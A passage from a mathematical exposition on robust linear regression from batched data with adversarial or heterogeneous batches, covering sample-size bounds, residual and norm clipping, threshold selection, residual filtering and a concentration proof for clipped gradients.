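
while the true mean gradient along $u$ is only $r$. The sample moves the gradient of its batch by about $rd/n$, so the batch has a squared deviation of about $r^2d^2/n^2$. Its share of the average over $G$ is that amount divided by $|G|$. When $r$ is large compared with $\sigma$, the condition allows a total of about $cr^2/n$, and therefore requires

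$$\frac{r^2d^2}{n^2|G|} \le \frac{c\,r^2}{n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n|G| \ge \frac{d^2}{c}.$$

For $d = 1000$ and $c = 1$ this is a million samples. With 1,000 good batches of 100, a tenth as many samples, $x_1$ alone contributes about $0.1\,r^2$ to the variance along $u$, while the condition with $c = 1$ allows $0.01\,r^2$ for all the batches together. Grouping the same samples into larger batches does not help, because although $x_1$ has less influence on its batch, there are fewer batches and the allowed variance is smaller.

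*Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) explains the obstacle using the fourth-order tensor $x^{\otimes 4}$, the array of all products of four coordinates of $x$. The usual proof bounds the norm of the average of these tensors. Each tensor has norm $\|x\|^4$, which is about $d^2$, so it takes about $d^2$ samples to bring the norm of the average down to a constant.

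The problem arises only because $w$ lines up with one of the samples. If $w$ were independent of $x_1$, then $x_1\cdot(w-w^*)$ would typically be about $r$ instead of $r\sqrt{d}$, and the sample's share of the variance would be negligible. The $d^2$ requirement therefore limits proofs that use a uniform bound for plain gradients, but some algorithms may still work with fewer samples.

Extreme label noise can also violate the condition, even at $w = w^*$. Suppose that one of the rare errors of $\pm 316$ from the earlier example occurs among the 1,000 batches of 100. With $d = 1000$, it contributes about 10 to the variance along its own feature vector, but the condition allows only 0.01. This case is easier to handle because the noise in a sample does not depend on $w$, so a proof can treat the few samples with extreme noise as corrupted from the start. That does not work for samples that line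 up with $w-w^*$, because every sample does at some $w$.

### Sample bounds in earlier work

For single samples ($n = 1$), Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in *Sever* that one fixed set of good samples satisfies the conditions at every $w$, given on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The proof first sets aside the rare samples whose feature vectors are longer than about $2\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{1/4}$. It then has to control the fourth moment of the remaining features in every direction $u$. Since $(x\cdot u)^4$ can still be of order $d^2/\varepsilon$, an error of $\varepsilon/d^2$ in the frequency of large values can change the fourth moment by a constant.

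The proof uses the VC inequality to keep the frequencies that accurate in all directions. Given about $d/\tau^2$ samples, this standard result guarantees that the share of samples in every half-space is within $\tau$ of its true probability. For $\tau = \varepsilon/d^2$, that is about $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Once the fourth moments are bounded, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for the covariance applies to the actual samples at every $w$.

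For $d = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $10^{17}$ samples, ignoring constants, so it has no direct practical use. The algorithm did well with far less data. In one experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained it on 3,084 samples with 410 features from a drug-discovery dataset, far fewer samples than $d^2 = 168{,}100$. With 10% outliers added, the mean squared test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. These results do not test the worst case above, because the outliers in the regression experiments pushed the fitted $w$ towards zero rather than towards the directions of individual good samples.

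Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reduce the requirement to order $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 for the same values of $d$ and $\varepsilon$. They report that an earlier method by Prasad and colleagues has a bound quadratic in $d$. They get the smaller requirement by letting the set of good samples change with $w$. At each $w$, they need only a subset that contains at least a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the data and meets two conditions. Its gradients must have a second moment of order $\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2$ in every direction, and their mean must be within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(\sigma+\|w-w^*\|)$ of the true mean. For example, the subset can leave out $x_1$ when $w-w^*$ points along $x_1$ and include it at other values of $w$.

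Leaving such samples out discards little data, because by Chebyshev's inequality $|x\cdot u|$ exceeds $40/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability at most $\varepsilon/1600$ for any fixed direction $u$. For the remaining samples, $|x\cdot u|$ has a bound that depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on $d$, so no single sample can dominate the average as $x_1$ did. The number of samples then needs to grow only in proportion to $d$ to cover all directions.

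The difficult step is finding one subset for each $w$ that works in all test directions $u$ at once, because different samples are extreme in different directions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first allow fractional weights instead of requiring each sample to be either kept or dropped. By convex duality, a single set of weights works for all directions if, for every weighted average over directions, some set of weights works for that average. They can then choose the weights after fixing the average, which is much easier.

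Their algorithm does not need to identify $S$. At each $w$, it searches for weights that minimize the largest second moment of the gradients, then takes a step along the weighted mean. An alternative algorithm in *Sever* also re-estimates the gradient at every step and allows the good set to depend on $w$. Diakonikolas and colleagues prefer *Sever*'s main algorithm in practice because the alternative has to process the whole dataset at every step.

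Both methods assume that most of the data is good. Das and colleagues consider it unclear whether a proof that ignores different samples at each $w$ can be extended to the case where good batches are a minority. Their algorithm carries its weights from one $w$ to the next, so the same good batches must behave well at every $w$. They therefore keep every sample and clip its residual, which lowers the dependence on the dimension from $d^2$ to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

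## Clipping large sample gradients and choosing the threshold

Clipping shrinks any sample gradient larger than a threshold $\kappa$, called the clipping level. This limits how far one sample can move its batch gradient, but if $\kappa$ is too small, clipping also removes most of the information about $w^*$. The right $\kappa$ depends on the distance from $w$ to $w^*$, which is unknown.

### Residual clipping and norm clipping

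*Residual clipping* limits the prediction error inside the gradient. It replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. With $r = w\cdot x - y$, the Huber loss is

$$\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\kappa,\\ \kappa|r|-\kappa^2/2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and its gradient, the clipped sample gradient, is

$$\begin{cases} (w\cdot x-y)\,x & \text{if } |w\cdot x-y|\le\kappa,\\ \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x-y)\,x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

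The Huber loss is convex, so a learner can find a point where the average clipped gradient is zero by ordinary minimization.

*Norm clipping* limits the length of the whole gradient vector $g$ and keeps its direction:

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\kappa}{\|g\|}\right) g .$$

It works for any model, because it needs only the gradient and not the residual.

In linear regression $\|g\| = |r|\,\|x\|$, so clipping a sample's gradient norm at $\kappa$ has the same effect as clipping its residual at $\kappa/\|x\|$. Residual clipping at a fixed $\kappa$ does not limit the feature vector, so the clipped gradient can be as long as $\kappa\|x\|$. This is at most $\kappa C_1\sqrt d$ for good samples, but an adversary can choose any $x$. Norm clipping bounds every gradient, but it does not clip a sample with an enormous residual if the feature vector is short enough. A typical feature vector has length about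 $\sqrt d$, so norm clipping needs a threshold about $\sqrt d$ times as large as residual clipping does to leave the same samples unclipped.

Das and colleagues clip residuals, but this alone does not neutralize adversarial batches. The earlier batch of identical data points, whose gradient can be any vector $v$, has a residual of only 1 in every sample, so clipping with any $\kappa \ge 1$ leaves it unchanged, and a filter still has to detect such batches.

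### Why the learner clips before averaging

Suppose $n = 100$, $x = 1$ in every sample, and $w - w^* = 2$. In 99 samples there is no noise and the residual is 2, but the last one has an extreme label error and a residual of 1000. The plain batch gradient is

$$\frac{99\cdot 2 + 1000}{100} = 11.98,$$

although the true mean gradient is 2. With $\kappa = 8$, clipping each sample first gives $(198+8)/100 = 2.06$. Clipping the average instead gives 8, which is still four times too large.

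If the bad residual is $-1000$, the plain average is $-8.02$. Clipping that average gives $-8$, so an SGD step would move $w$ away from $w^*$. Clipping each sample's gradient before averaging gives $1.90$. A lower threshold for the average would shorten the wrong step but not correct its sign, because the bad sample has already outweighed the 99 ordinary ones.

In more than one dimension, clipping the norm of the average gradient leaves its direction unchanged, and that direction may be almost entirely that of one sample. But a server that receives only batch gradients from its workers can clip only these averages, and it must set its thresholds by comparing workers with one another.

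### The cost of a wrong threshold

Let $x = \pm 1$, with no noise and $w - w^* = 2$. Every sample gradient is then 2. Clipping with $\kappa = 0.1$ reduces each gradient to 0.1, and the clipped gradients would still be 0.1 if $w - w^*$ were 200.

This makes corruption easier to hide. Suppose half of the batches are adversarial and their gradients cancel the good ones, so the average is zero and $w$ looks like a solution. Without clipping, the gradients are $2$ and $-2$, with variance 4. Clipping at $\kappa = 0.1$ reduces them to $0.1$ and $-0.1$, with variance 0.01. For $n = 100$, the condition on the good batches allows a variance of order $\|w-w^*\|^2/n = 0.04$, so the clipped attack would not be detected.

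A large $\kappa$ allows the rare huge terms again. For the earlier sample $x_1$ that lines up with $w-w^*$, with $d = 1000$ and $\|w-w^*\| = r$, clipping the residual of $r\sqrt d \approx 31.6\,r$ at $8r$ reduces the gradient component along $x_1$ from $1000\,r$ to about $253\,r$. Among 1,000 good batches of 100, the sample's contribution to the variance falls from $0.1\,r^2$ to $0.0064\,r^2$, below the allowed $0.01\,r^2$. A threshold above $31.6\,r$ would leave this sample unchanged.

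In general, clipping reduces the component from $rd$ to $\kappa\sqrt d$. If $\kappa$ is a fixed multiple of $r$, this sample then requires a total sample size of order $d$ rather than $d^2$. The theorem of Das and colleagues that bounds the variance at every $w$ is more sensitive to the threshold, because the number of good batches it requires grows as $\kappa^8$, so doubling $\kappa$ multiplies that number by 256.

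For Gaussian features with mean zero, the loss of signal has an exact formula. By Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, the mean clipped gradient is

$$\Pr\big(|w\cdot x-y|\le\kappa\big)\;\Sigma(w-w^*),$$

whatever the distribution of the independent noise. If the noise is also Gaussian, a threshold of one standard deviation of the residual keeps 68% of the mean gradient, and two standard deviations keep 95%. At a tenth of a standard deviation, only 8% remains.

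### The range of thresholds that works

Without Gaussian features, the threshold must be larger to guarantee that enough of the gradient remains. Write

$$s = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot(w-w^*))^2\big]}$$

for the typical prediction error caused by the wrong parameter alone. It lies between $\|w-w^*\|/\sqrt{C_3}$ and $\|w-w^*\|$. Suppose also that the noise satisfies $\mathbb{E}|\xi|^p \le C_p\sigma^p$ for some $p\ge 2$. If only the variance is bounded, this holds with $p = 2$ and $C_p = 1$. Das and colleagues require

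$$\kappa \;\ge\; \max\left\{8\sqrt{C}\,s,\;\; 2(8C_pC)^{1/p}\sigma,\;\; 2\left(\frac{8C_p\sqrt{n\alpha}}{\log(2/\alpha)}\right)^{\!1/(p-1)}\!\sigma\right\}.$$

The upper limit has the same form with larger constants, so $\kappa$ must be of order $\|w-w^*\|$ plus a multiple of $\sigma$ that depends on the noise moments.

That multiple can be large. For $n = 100$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $C = 3$, the lower limit at $w = w^*$ is about $82\sigma$ if we assume only that the noise has bounded variance. For Gaussian noise, which allows $p = 4$ and $C_4 = 3$, it is about $10\sigma$. Farther from $w^*$, the first term dominates, and the limit is about $139\sigma$ when $\Sigma = I$ and $\|w-w^*\| = 10\sigma$.

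For any $\kappa$ above the lower limit, Das and colleagues prove that the mean clipped gradient has length at least

$$\frac{11}{16\,C_3}\,\|w-w^*\| \;-\; \frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{8\sqrt{n\alpha}}\,\sigma .$$

The unclipped mean gradient has length at least $\|w-w^*\|/C_3$, so clipping reduces this lower bound by less than a third, plus a small term due to noise.

The proof looks at the component along the unit vector $u$ that points from $w^*$ to $w$. Without clipping, its mean is $\|w-w^*\|\,\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot u)^2]$. Clipping changes a sample only when $|x\cdot(w-w^*) - \xi| > \kappa$, and then either $|x\cdot(w-w^*)|$ or $|\xi|$ is at least $\kappa/2$. The change in the component is at most

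$$\|w-w^*\|(x\cdot u)^2 + |\xi|\,|x\cdot u| .$$

This leaves four contributions to bound:

- The first term, when $|x\cdot(w-w^*)|\ge\kappa/2$. Hypercontractivity and Markov's inequality show that this happens with probability at most $1/(256C)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the contribution is at most $1/16$ of the unclipped mean.
- The first term, when $|\xi|\ge\kappa/2$. This happens with probability at most $1/(8C)$. Since the noise is independent of $x$, the contribution is at most $1/8$ of the unclipped mean.
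- The second term, when $|x\cdot(w-w^*)|\ge\kappa/2$. A similar calculation gives at most another $1/16$.
- The second term, when $|\xi|\ge\kappa/2$. The contribution is at most $C_p\sigma^p/(\kappa/2)^{p-1}$, and the last part of the lower limit on $\kappa$ makes this no larger than $\log(2/\alpha)\,\sigma/(8\sqrt{n\alpha})$.

The first three contributions add up to $1/4$, which leaves $3/4$ of the unclipped mean, slightly more than the $11/16$ in the theorem. Das and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the second contribution too. With their constants, that gives about 0.35, which is too large for their stated factor. Using the independence of the noise reduces it to $1/8$, which is small enough.

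The fourth contribution arises because noise with mean zero can have a nonzero mean after clipping. In the skewed population from earlier, clipping the rare gradients of 31.6 at 8 reduces the mean gradient from 0.032 to 0.008. The theorem requires a threshold high enough to keep this loss comparable to the final error that Das and colleagues guarantee for $w$. That error is also of order $\log(2/\alpha)\,\sigma/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ if $C$ and $C_3$ are constants. It shrinks as $n$ grows, so the threshold must rise, in proportion to $\sqrt n$ if the noise is assumed only to have bounded variance.

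### Solving for the threshold and the parameter together

The learner wants a $w$ at which the average clipped gradient is nearly zero, but that point depends on $\kappa$, while the correct $\kappa$ depends on $w$. Das and colleagues solve for both with a subroutine called FindClippingParameter. It receives the current weights of the batches and two constants, $a_1$ and $a_2$, then works as follows:

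1. Start with $\kappa = \infty$, which means no clipping.
2. Minimize the weighted average of the clipped loss until its gradient is nearly zero, and call the resulting point $w$.
3. Compute a proposed threshold, $\kappa_{\text{new}} = \max\{a_1\sqrt{L},\,a_2\sigma\}$, where $L$ is the average clipped loss at $w$.
4. If $\kappa_{\text{new}}$ is at least $\kappa/2$, stop and return the current $\kappa$ and $w$. Otherwise replace $\kappa$ by $\kappa_{\text{new}}$ and go back to step 2.

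The square root of the loss is on the same scale as a residual, and the floor $a_2\sigma$ keeps $\kappa$ from becoming too small when the fit is good.

We now apply the steps to the earlier example of 1,000 batches, in which $x = 1$ and $w^* = 2$ but one batch has labels of $-7000$. We ignore the noise in the good labels and set $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2\sigma = 1$.

| Round | $\kappa$ | $w$ | Average clipped loss | Proposed $\kappa$ |
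|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\infty$ | $-5.00$ | 24,490 | 469 |
| 2 | 469 | 1.53 | 3,177 | 169 |
| 3 | 169 | 1.83 | 1,170 | 103 |

The subroutine stops after the third round because 103 is more than half of 169. The estimate has moved from $-5$ to 1.83.

The loop always ends, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the largest label in the data. After the first round, $\kappa$ is at most $a_1$ times that label, or $a_2\sigma$ if that is greater. Each round except the last at least halves $\kappa$, which never falls below $a_2\sigma$. An adversary who makes its labels a million times larger therefore adds about 20 rounds.

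The returned $\kappa$ is never smaller than the threshold proposed at the returned $w$. Lowering $\kappa$ lowers every sample's clipped loss, and minimizing again lowers the average further, so the proposed threshold never rises from one round to the next. The stopping rule ensures that the returned $\kappa$ is at most twice the last proposed threshold.

The proof then replaces the loss with a quantity that is easier to relate to $\|w-w^*\|$, the average absolute residual. Write $v_b$ for this average within batch $b$ and $\bar v$ for the weighted average of $v_b$ over all batches. Das and colleagues show that

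$$\max\Big\{\frac{a_1}{2}\,\bar v,\;a_2\sigma\Big\} \;\le\; \kappa \;\le\; \max\big\{4a_1^2\,\bar v,\;a_2\sigma\big\}.$$

The clipped loss of a sample is at most $\kappa$ times its absolute residual, so $L\le\kappa\bar v$. If the threshold is above the floor, the stopping rule gives $\kappa\le 2a_1\sqrt L$, and combining the two inequalities gives the upper bound $\kappa\le 4a_1^2\bar v$.

### Removing batches with unusual residuals

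This bound is useful only if $\bar v$ reflects the good batches. In the example, at $w = 1.83$, the good batches have an average absolute residual of 0.17, but the corrupted batch has one of about 7,002 and raises $\bar v$ to 7.2. The threshold of 169 is therefore far too high for the good data. Das and colleagues check for this problem before they examine any gradients.

Even without clipping, the averages $v_b$ of the good batches stay close together. An absolute residual contains only one factor of $x$, while a gradient contains two, so a sample that lines up with $w - w^*$ has much less influence. With enough good batches, the variance of $v_b$ among them is at most a constant times

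$$\frac{\sigma^2 + C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,|w\cdot x-y|\big)^2}{n}$$

at every $w$.

The algorithm estimates the unknown expectation with a high quantile of the $v_b$, chosen so that the batches above it have a total weight of at most $\alpha m/4$. An adversary can raise this quantile but cannot push it below the median $v_b$ of the good batches, as long as the good batches retain three quarters of their total weight. In that case, the good batches at or above their median still have a weight of at least $|G|/4$, so they cannot all lie above the quantile.

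The algorithm then compares the variance of $v_b$ across all batches with the estimated variance for good batches, allowing an extra factor of order $\log^2(2/\alpha)$. If the variance is too large, it filters the $v_b$, either lowering the weight of outlying batches or splitting the data into two overlapping groups. FindClippingParameter then starts again with the new weights. In the example, giving the corrupted batch zero weight leads to $w = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the floor.

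If the variance passes the check, $\bar v$ must be close to the median $v_b$ of the good batches. Good batches on each side of that median hold at least $\alpha/4$ of the total weight, so a mean far from the median would produce a large variance. The distance is at most $\sqrt{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v_b)/\alpha}$. For batches that are large enough compared with $1/\alpha$, Das and colleagues obtain

$$\frac34\,\mathbb{E}\,|x\cdot(w-w^*)| - \sigma \;\le\; \bar v \;\le\; \frac43\,\mathbb{E}\,|x\cdot(w-w^*)| + 2\sigma .$$

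Hypercontractivity implies that $\mathbb{E}|x\cdot(w-w^*)|$ is at least $s/\sqrt{8C}$, and this expectation is never more than $s$. So $\bar v$ estimates $\|w-w^*\|$ to within a constant factor, apart from an error of order $\sigma$, and the returned $\kappa$ lies in the range that works. The algorithm next filters the clipped gradients, and it also uses $\bar v$ to decide how much variance to allow in them.

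Adversarial batches may remain after this check, because an adversary can match the average absolute residual of the good batches while choosing the signs of its residuals and its feature vectors so that its gradient points in a harmful direction. The residual filter only has to make the threshold reliable, since the gradient filter handles harmful directions.

The theorem shows how the data requirement grows with $d$, but the constants in its proof are too large for practical use. The proof sets $a_1 = 256\sqrt2\,C/3$, which is about 362 for Gaussian features, so the threshold $\kappa$ is at least 181 times the average absolute residual. With $d = 1000$, this threshold would not even clip the sample $x_1$, whose residual is about 32 times $\|w-w^*\|$. A practical threshold would have to be much lower.

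### Clipping to limit other subpopulations

Clipping is also useful without an attacker, when the data come from several groups. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) studies sources that belong to unknown subpopulations, such as film viewers with different tastes. Each batch comes from one subpopulation, and the goal is to recover the regression vector $w^*$ of a chosen one. The other subpopulations may have different feature distributions, and their labels may follow any rule.

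The learner has one batch known to come from the chosen subpopulation, but this batch is too small to determine $w^*$. It uses the batch to identify relevant data elsewhere and takes gradient steps towards $w^*$. To reduce the data it needs, it first finds a small set of directions that contains nearly all of the chosen subpopulation's mean gradient. It finds them using the matrix $\sum_i p_i\,g_ig_i^\top$, where $p_i$ is subpopulation $i$'s share of the batches and $g_i$ is its mean gradient.

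Without clipping, a tiny subpopulation can dominate this matrix. Suppose the chosen subpopulation has 10% of the batches and a mean gradient of length 1, while another has 0.1% of the batches and a mean gradient of length 1000. The first contributes $0.1\cdot 1^2 = 0.1$ and the second contributes $0.001\cdot 1000^2 = 1000$.

Jain and colleagues scale the features so that the eigenvalues of the chosen subpopulation's $\Sigma$ lie between 1 and $C_3$, and assume that those of every other subpopulation are also at most $C_3$. They show that after residual clipping at $\kappa$, every subpopulation's mean gradient has length at most $\kappa\sqrt{C_3}$, and its batch gradients have variance at most $\kappa^2C_3/n$ in every direction. The proof is short because the residual factor is at most $\kappa$, which leaves only the second moment of $x$ to bound. With $\kappa = 8$ and $C_3 = 1$, the small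 subpopulation contributes at most $0.001\cdot 64 = 0.064$, which is less than the chosen subpopulation contributes if clipping barely changes the chosen subpopulation's mean gradient.

The same bound explains why the method can handle infinitely many subpopulations. Their contributions $p_i\|g_i\|^2$ add up to at most $\kappa^2C_3$, so only a limited number of directions can outweigh the chosen subpopulation's direction. This argument favours a small $\kappa$, but the chosen subpopulation's own gradient needs a large one. For any tolerance $\rho > 0$, Jain and colleagues show that if

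$$\kappa^2 \;\ge\; \frac{8\,C\,C_3}{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot x)^2\big],$$

where the expectation is over the chosen subpopulation, then clipping changes its mean gradient by at most $\rho\,\|w-w^*\|$. For $C = 3$, $C_3 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$, the threshold is about 7 times the root-mean-square residual.

Unlike the bound of Das and colleagues, this one has no separate noise term, so the bias disappears as $w$ approaches $w^*$. This is because it also assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero, so clipping removes equal amounts from both sides. Jain and colleagues argue that this assumption is not limiting. For example, subtracting samples in pairs makes any independent noise symmetric, but it also removes constant features, including the $x = 1$ of the skewed population.

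The threshold is easier to find in this setting. At each step $w$ is already fixed, so there is no need to solve for $w$ and $\kappa$ together. The algorithm takes fresh samples from the known batch, divides them into groups, and computes the mean squared residual in each. It takes the median $\theta$ of these means and sets

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{32\,(C+1)\,C_3\,(\theta+17\sigma^2)}{\rho}} .$$

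The median protects the estimate from rare, very large residuals, and the added $17\sigma^2$ covers the case where $\theta$ is too low. With high probability, $\kappa$ is then large enough for the bias bound to hold and at most a constant factor larger than necessary.

This rule would not be safe in the adversarial setting, where the learner has no batch it can trust. The bounds on other subpopulations would also fail, because they assume that $x$ has a bounded second moment. An adversary can use feature vectors of any length, and residual clipping does not shorten them.

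## Proof that clipped gradients of good batches concentrate

Das and colleagues prove the uniform condition for clipped gradients by limiting each sample's gradient a second time, only within the proof, and then applying standard tail bounds. The number of good batches they require is nearly proportional to $d$ but grows very fast with $n$ and $\kappa$, and much of that growth seems to come from the proof method.

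### The theorem

Let $\psi_\kappa(r) = \max(-\kappa, \min(\kappa, r))$, so that the clipped sample gradient is $\psi_\kappa(r)\,x$ with $r = w\cdot x - y$. Write $g_b(w,\kappa)$ for its average over batch $b$ and $\bar g(w,\kappa)$ for its expected value under the true distribution. With $s^2 = \mathbb{E}[((w-w^*)\cdot x)^2]$ as before, let

$$V = \sigma^2 + C s^2 .$$

By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, $V$ is an upper bound on the variance of one unclipped sample gradient in any direction.

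The theorem applies to every $\mu$ between 1 and $d^4n^2/C$. If $|G|$ is at least of order $\mu^4 n^2 d\log d$, then with probability at least $1 - 4/d^2$,

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\Big(u\cdot\big(g_b(w,\kappa)-\bar g(w,\kappa)\big)\Big)^2 \;\le\; c\,\frac{V}{n}$$

for all $w$, all unit vectors $u$ and all $\kappa$ with $\kappa^2\le\mu V$, where $c$ is a constant. The number $\mu$ expresses how high the threshold may be relative to $V$. The deviations are from the mean clipped gradient, so the theorem does not cover the bias from clipping, which the lower limit on $\kappa$ controls.

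After clipping, the earlier sample $x_1$, which lines up with $w-w^*$, contributes about

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d}{n^2|G|} \;\le\; \frac{\mu V d}{n^2|G|}$$

to the left side. This is within the allowed $cV/n$ once $n|G|\ge \mu d/c$. Take $d = 1000$, $\Sigma = I$, $C = 3$, $c = 1$, no noise, and $\kappa = 8\|w-w^*\|$. Then $\mu = 64/3$, and this sample requires a total of about 21,000 samples, compared with 333,000 without clipping. The proof must also rule out that many moderately large samples line up in some direction.

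### A second truncation

A clipped gradient can still have a large component along $u$, because $x\cdot u$ can be as large as $C_1\sqrt d$. Das and colleagues therefore limit this factor too, at a level $\rho$ that they choose at the end:

$$\psi_\kappa(r)\,(x\cdot u) \;=\; \psi_\kappa(r)\,\psi_\rho(x\cdot u) \;+\; \psi_\kappa(r)\,\big(x\cdot u-\psi_\rho(x\cdot u)\big).$$

The first term is at most $\kappa\rho$, and the second is zero unless $|x\cdot u|>\rho$. The learner does not perform this truncation, which would be different for every $u$.

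For sample $i$ of batch $b$, let $Z_{bi}$ and $\tilde Z_{bi}$ be the two terms minus their expected values. Since $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$, the left side of the theorem is at most

$$\frac{2}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_{bi}\Big)^2 \;+\; \frac{2}{n|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde Z_{bi}^2 .$$

Jensen's inequality bounds the second sum, since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. This bound loses the factor of $1/n$ that averaging within a batch provides. The remainder must be small enough without that factor, so $\rho^2$ has to grow in proportion to $n$.

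### The bounded part at one point

Fix $w$, $u$ and $\kappa$, and let $T_b = \sum_i Z_{bi}$. The terms are independent with mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[T_b^2] = n\,\mathbb{E}[Z_{bi}^2]$. Truncation never increases the absolute value of $r\,(x\cdot u)$, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_{bi}^2]\le V$. The expected value of $T_b^2/n^2$ is therefore at most $V/n$, as the theorem requires. We still need to show that the average of $T_b^2$ over the actual good batches is unlikely to be much larger than its expected value.

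Each $Z_{bi}$ is at most $2\kappa\rho$ in absolute value. A sum of $n$ such independent terms is *sub-Gaussian*, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian, in this case one with variance $n(2\kappa\rho)^2$. The square of a sub-Gaussian variable has heavier tails, but they still fall off exponentially. A variable $X$ with mean zero is *sub-exponential* with parameter $\lambda$ if

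$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{hX}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2h^2/2}\qquad\text{for all } |h|\le 1/\lambda .$$

For $T_b^2-\mathbb{E}[T_b^2]$, Das and colleagues use $\lambda = 16n(2\kappa\rho)^2 = 64n\kappa^2\rho^2$.

*Bernstein's inequality* bounds the average $\bar X$ of independent sub-exponential variables. For $|G|$ of them with the same $\lambda$, it gives

$$\Pr(\bar X>t)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big[-\frac{|G|}{2}\min\Big(\frac{t^2}{\lambda^2},\frac{t}{\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

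*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) has a short proof. After rescaling so that $\lambda=1$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{h|G|\bar X}$ shows that the probability is at most $e^{|G|(h^2/2-ht)}$ for any $h$ between 0 and 1, and choosing $h=\min(1,t)$ gives the result. Averaging makes moderate deviations behave like Gaussian ones, and the exponential tail matters only for very large deviations. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) remarks that this mixture of two tails can come as a surprise, since one might expect only an exponential tail.

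Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided $|G|\ge 2\ln(1/\delta)$:

$$\frac1{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}T_b^2\;\le\; nV+64\,n\kappa^2\rho^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|G|}} .$$

The failure probability $\delta$ enters only through its logarithm, which matters because the next step needs an extremely small $\delta$.

### From one point to every w, u and κ

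A *net* for a region is a finite set of points such that every point in the region is within a given distance of one of them. For example, *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2021) uses the fact that $9^d$ points are enough to come within $1/4$ of every unit vector in $d$ dimensions. For a smaller distance $\tau$, the number of points is about $(2/\tau)^d$, so its logarithm is about $d\log(2/\tau)$.

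Das and colleagues combine three nets:

| Quantity | Region | Distance to the nearest net point |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | unit vectors | $1/(24C_1d^5n^3)$ |
| $w$ | within $R=d^2\sigma n$ of $w^*$ | $\sigma/(12C_1^2dn)$ |
| $\kappa$ | from 0 to $2d^4\sigma n^2$ | $\sigma/(12C_1dn)$ |

The probability that the bound fails for at least one combination of net points is at most $\delta$ times the number of combinations. For $d=1000$, $n=100$ and $C_1=1$ there are about $e^{85{,}000}$ combinations, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ must be somewhat above 85,000. Chebyshev's inequality would require more than $e^{85{,}000}$ batches to achieve this. In general, $\ln(1/\delta)$ must be of order $d\log(C_1dn)$. This gives the factor $d\log d$ in the theorem, because $\log(C_1dn)$ and $\log d$ are of the same order if $n$ is at most a fixed power of $d$.

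The bound must also hold between net points. Clipping two numbers to the same interval never moves them farther apart, and $\|x\|\le C_1\sqrt d$. So the bounded term changes by at most $C_1^2dh$ when $w$ moves by a distance $h$, by at most $\kappa C_1\sqrt d\,h$ when $u$ moves by $h$, and by at most $C_1\sqrt d\,h$ when $\kappa$ changes by $h$. For the distances in the table, these changes total at most $\sigma/(4n)$. Including the change in the expected value, $T_b$ changes by at most $\sigma/2$, which is small compared with the $\sqrt{nV}$ that the bound allows for a typical $T_b$.

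The proof needs the technical condition on the length of $x$ at this step, and $C_1$ affects the number of batches only through the logarithm. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that the condition is not restrictive, because truncating hypercontractive features at a length of order $\sqrt d$ barely changes $\Sigma$ or $C$. A learner can therefore discard samples with longer feature vectors before it starts.

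No finite net covers every $w$, so Das and colleagues handle distant parameters by rescaling. Suppose $w$ lies at a distance $D>R$ from $w^*$. Move it along the same line to a point $w'$ at distance $R$, and reduce the threshold to $\kappa'=\kappa R/D$. Multiplying the clipped residual at $w'$ by $D/R$ gives

$$\psi_\kappa\Big(x\cdot(w-w^*)-\frac{D}{R}\,\xi\Big),$$

which differs from the clipped residual at $w$ only in the coefficient of the noise. The difference is at most $|\xi|D/R$. By Markov's inequality, the average of $\xi^2$ over the good samples is at most $d^2\sigma^2$ with probability at least $1-1/d^2$. Because $R$ is so large, the noise then adds only about $C_1^2D^2/d$ to the average of $T_b^2$, up to a constant. The bound allows at least $nCD^2/C_3$, which is much more when $d$ is large. In the printed proof, the noise has the coefficient $R/D$ instead of $D/R$, but the argument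 still works with the correct one. The upper limit on $\mu$ ensures that $\kappa'$ stays within the range of the third net.

These extensions only increase the constants. For all $w$, $u$ and allowed $\kappa$ at once, the average of $T_b^2$ is at most

$$13\,nV+384\,n\kappa^2\rho^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|G|}} .$$

### The remainder

The remainder of a sample is at most $\kappa\,|x\cdot u|$ if $|x\cdot u|>\rho$, and zero otherwise. The average of $\tilde Z_{bi}^2$ over the good samples is therefore at most $2\kappa^2$ times the sum of the good-sample average and the expected value of $(x\cdot u)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{|x\cdot u|>\rho\}$.

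Hypercontractivity bounds the expected value. Whenever $|x\cdot u|>\rho$, we have $(x\cdot u)^2\le(x\cdot u)^4/\rho^2$, so the expected value is at most $C/\rho^2$.

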